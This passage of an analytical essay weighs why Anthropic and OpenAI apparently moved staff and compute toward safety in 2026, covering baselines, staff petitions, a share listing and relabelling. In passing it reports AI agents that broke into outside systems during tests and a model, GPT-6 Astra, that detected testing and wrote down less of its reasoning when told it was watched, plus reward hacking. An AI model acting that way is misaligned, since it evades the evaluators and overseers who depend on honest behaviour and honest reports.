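The companies supplied all these figures without a full account of what each kind of safety work received before, so we can't calculate the new shares. For example, if Anthropic's two autumn groups total 140 people, they would more than double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai estimated the company had in March. But Anthropic objected strongly to that estimate, so it's possible that it had 600, in which case the groups would add less than a quarter.

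Even a good baseline for total safety staff would not show how those staff are divided between areas. The hypothetical company in this table has 200 safety staff and transfers in 100 more, 80 to security and 20 to alignment.

| Kind of work | Staff before | Staff after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 100 | 120 | 50% | 40% |
| Security | 50 | 130 | 25% | 43% |
| Trust and safety | 50 | 50 | 25% | 17% |

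A company could truthfully announce that it had strengthened alignment even if alignment had become a smaller part of its safety portfolio. Anthropic named four areas that gained people but did not say how many went to each, so its announcement is consistent with a large shift either towards alignment or away from it.

Chen's figure is just as hard to use, because the share of OpenAI's computing that safety received before is unknown. If it was 2%, an extra 5% to 10% of the total would make safety's share three and a half to six times as large. If it was 20%, the same shift would increase that share by a quarter to a half.

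Anthropic could easily fix part of this problem. It has already published that safety accounted for 6% of its research computing during one week in July. If it published the same measurement for a week in December, using the same definitions, outsiders could see whether the share had changed.

### Did the evidence cause the moves?

The timing of OpenAI's response favours the threat-model view, since the company announced the pause and the wider monitoring within a month of tracing the attack to its own agents. However, a company that cared only about lawsuits might have introduced much the same monitoring.

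Evidence of danger had less effect on what OpenAI released. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She blames competition, since a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. New evidence may therefore lead the company to move money into monitoring fairly easily, but not to delay a release, because it would lose too much by waiting.

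Anthropic's case is less clear, partly because Amodei's statements seem to conflict. In September he cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down. In November he said that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the training delay. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* nevertheless presents the staff moves as a response to the summer's incidents. Amodei was most likely denying a new, undisclosed incident at Anthropic, and the earlier incidents had probably already changed his view. His denial was also about the delay, so it may not apply to every staff move.

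Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay also changed. According to Tech Trenches, the October prospectus said the delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. The November essay added better alignment as a second reason. Investors would worry most about theft, so Anthropic may have left alignment out of the prospectus because it was written for them. Or alignment may have become a reason only later, when Anthropic had the extra time.

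The delay and the transfers are not independent evidence, because a company that postpones pre-training from November to January has less for its pre-training team to do and can lend those people to safety projects with less disruption to its other work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic would postpone training again if its safety work fell short. If the transferred staff went back as soon as large-scale training resumed, the moves would look more like a temporary use of spare staff time than a lasting change in the portfolio.

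### Pressure from staff, the public and governments

Employees began pressing the companies soon after the break-in. In late July, more than 1,000 people across the major AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, in comments that drew more than 150 million views. That week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies. He had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials in July.

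Coxon's resignation and the public alarm that followed can't have caused OpenAI's August measures, which came first. Most of Anthropic's known transfers came later, when politicians were paying attention and Rodriguez could cite polling showing that two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Anthropic also wanted Congress to require stronger safety measures, which is easier to ask for when a company can say it already takes many of them.

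Pressure from employees is hard to separate from a change in threat models, because many of these employees help write the models. Researchers' worries may also be the best evidence of risk a company has. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" on 6 September and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Inc. Russia reports that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies later told Axios about internal doubts that the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe to release.

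### The share listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and published Amodei's essay on the transfers 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came shortly before or after a product launch or financing event, though it admits it cannot prove that anyone planned this. The pattern is weaker than it looks because such events were frequent. Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November, so every day from 22 September to the end of November was within 17 days of one of these events.

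Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close. Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce fell after Amodei described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software. Some people may have bought Anthropic's shares because of the passage about software and ignored the one about safety.

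The listing explains the publicity better than it explains the work. Anthropic decided on the delay before the prospectus came out, and warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have little reason to take that risk just before selling shares. Scripps News also reports that Anthropic held back the general release of some new advanced models, a decision Amodei called costly, though it continued to update its Mythos and Fable models.

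In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. The autumn of 2026 could include examples of all three.

### New work or new labels

A transfer can also be partly a change in what the work is called. Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and its pre-training data to improve alignment. An engineer who built such environments for the reinforcement learning team could now build them for an alignment project with the same tools. The transfer can still make sense, because badly designed rewards can cause reward hacking, and the person who used to write them may be the right one to repair them. But if part of this work would have happened anyway, counting transfers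 overstates how much new safety effort the company gains.

The 14-day rule gives staff a reason to stretch the labels further. For those two weeks, researchers can use the newest model on projects that count as safety work but not on those that count as capability work, and Anthropic decides which projects are which. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as either. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not say whether anyone outside Anthropic will check that the rule is followed or log which jobs used the new model. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could do both, and their records would be more useful than another headcount.

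Relabelling is unlikely to explain all of the change. Inference engineers make models run faster and more cheaply for customers, and a company could rename little of that work as alignment, so their transfer to security or monitoring probably involved different work. The speed of the moves is also evidence against a strong version of the view that people and habit decide the mix. If that version were right, a portfolio should take years to catch up with its leaders' beliefs, but Anthropic found dozens of employees whose skills were useful elsewhere within a few months. It may take much longer to turn them into good interpretability researchers.

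### The companies that have not reported moves

Other developers saw the same evidence, and Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. If developers divide their safety work according to their threat models, both companies should have moved people towards alignment, monitoring and security too. The accounts cited here give no comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but that is only weak evidence that they moved nobody, since large companies often reassign engineers without announcing it. Google DeepMind had created its Deep Alignment team before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so any later growth in that team may have had an earlier cause.

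Google and Meta would be especially useful comparisons because their shares had been publicly traded for years. If they also moved engineers from training to safety in the second half of 2026, a coming share sale could not be the reason. If they moved very few, the difference would have to come from how their leaders interpreted the evidence or how much pressure each company was under.
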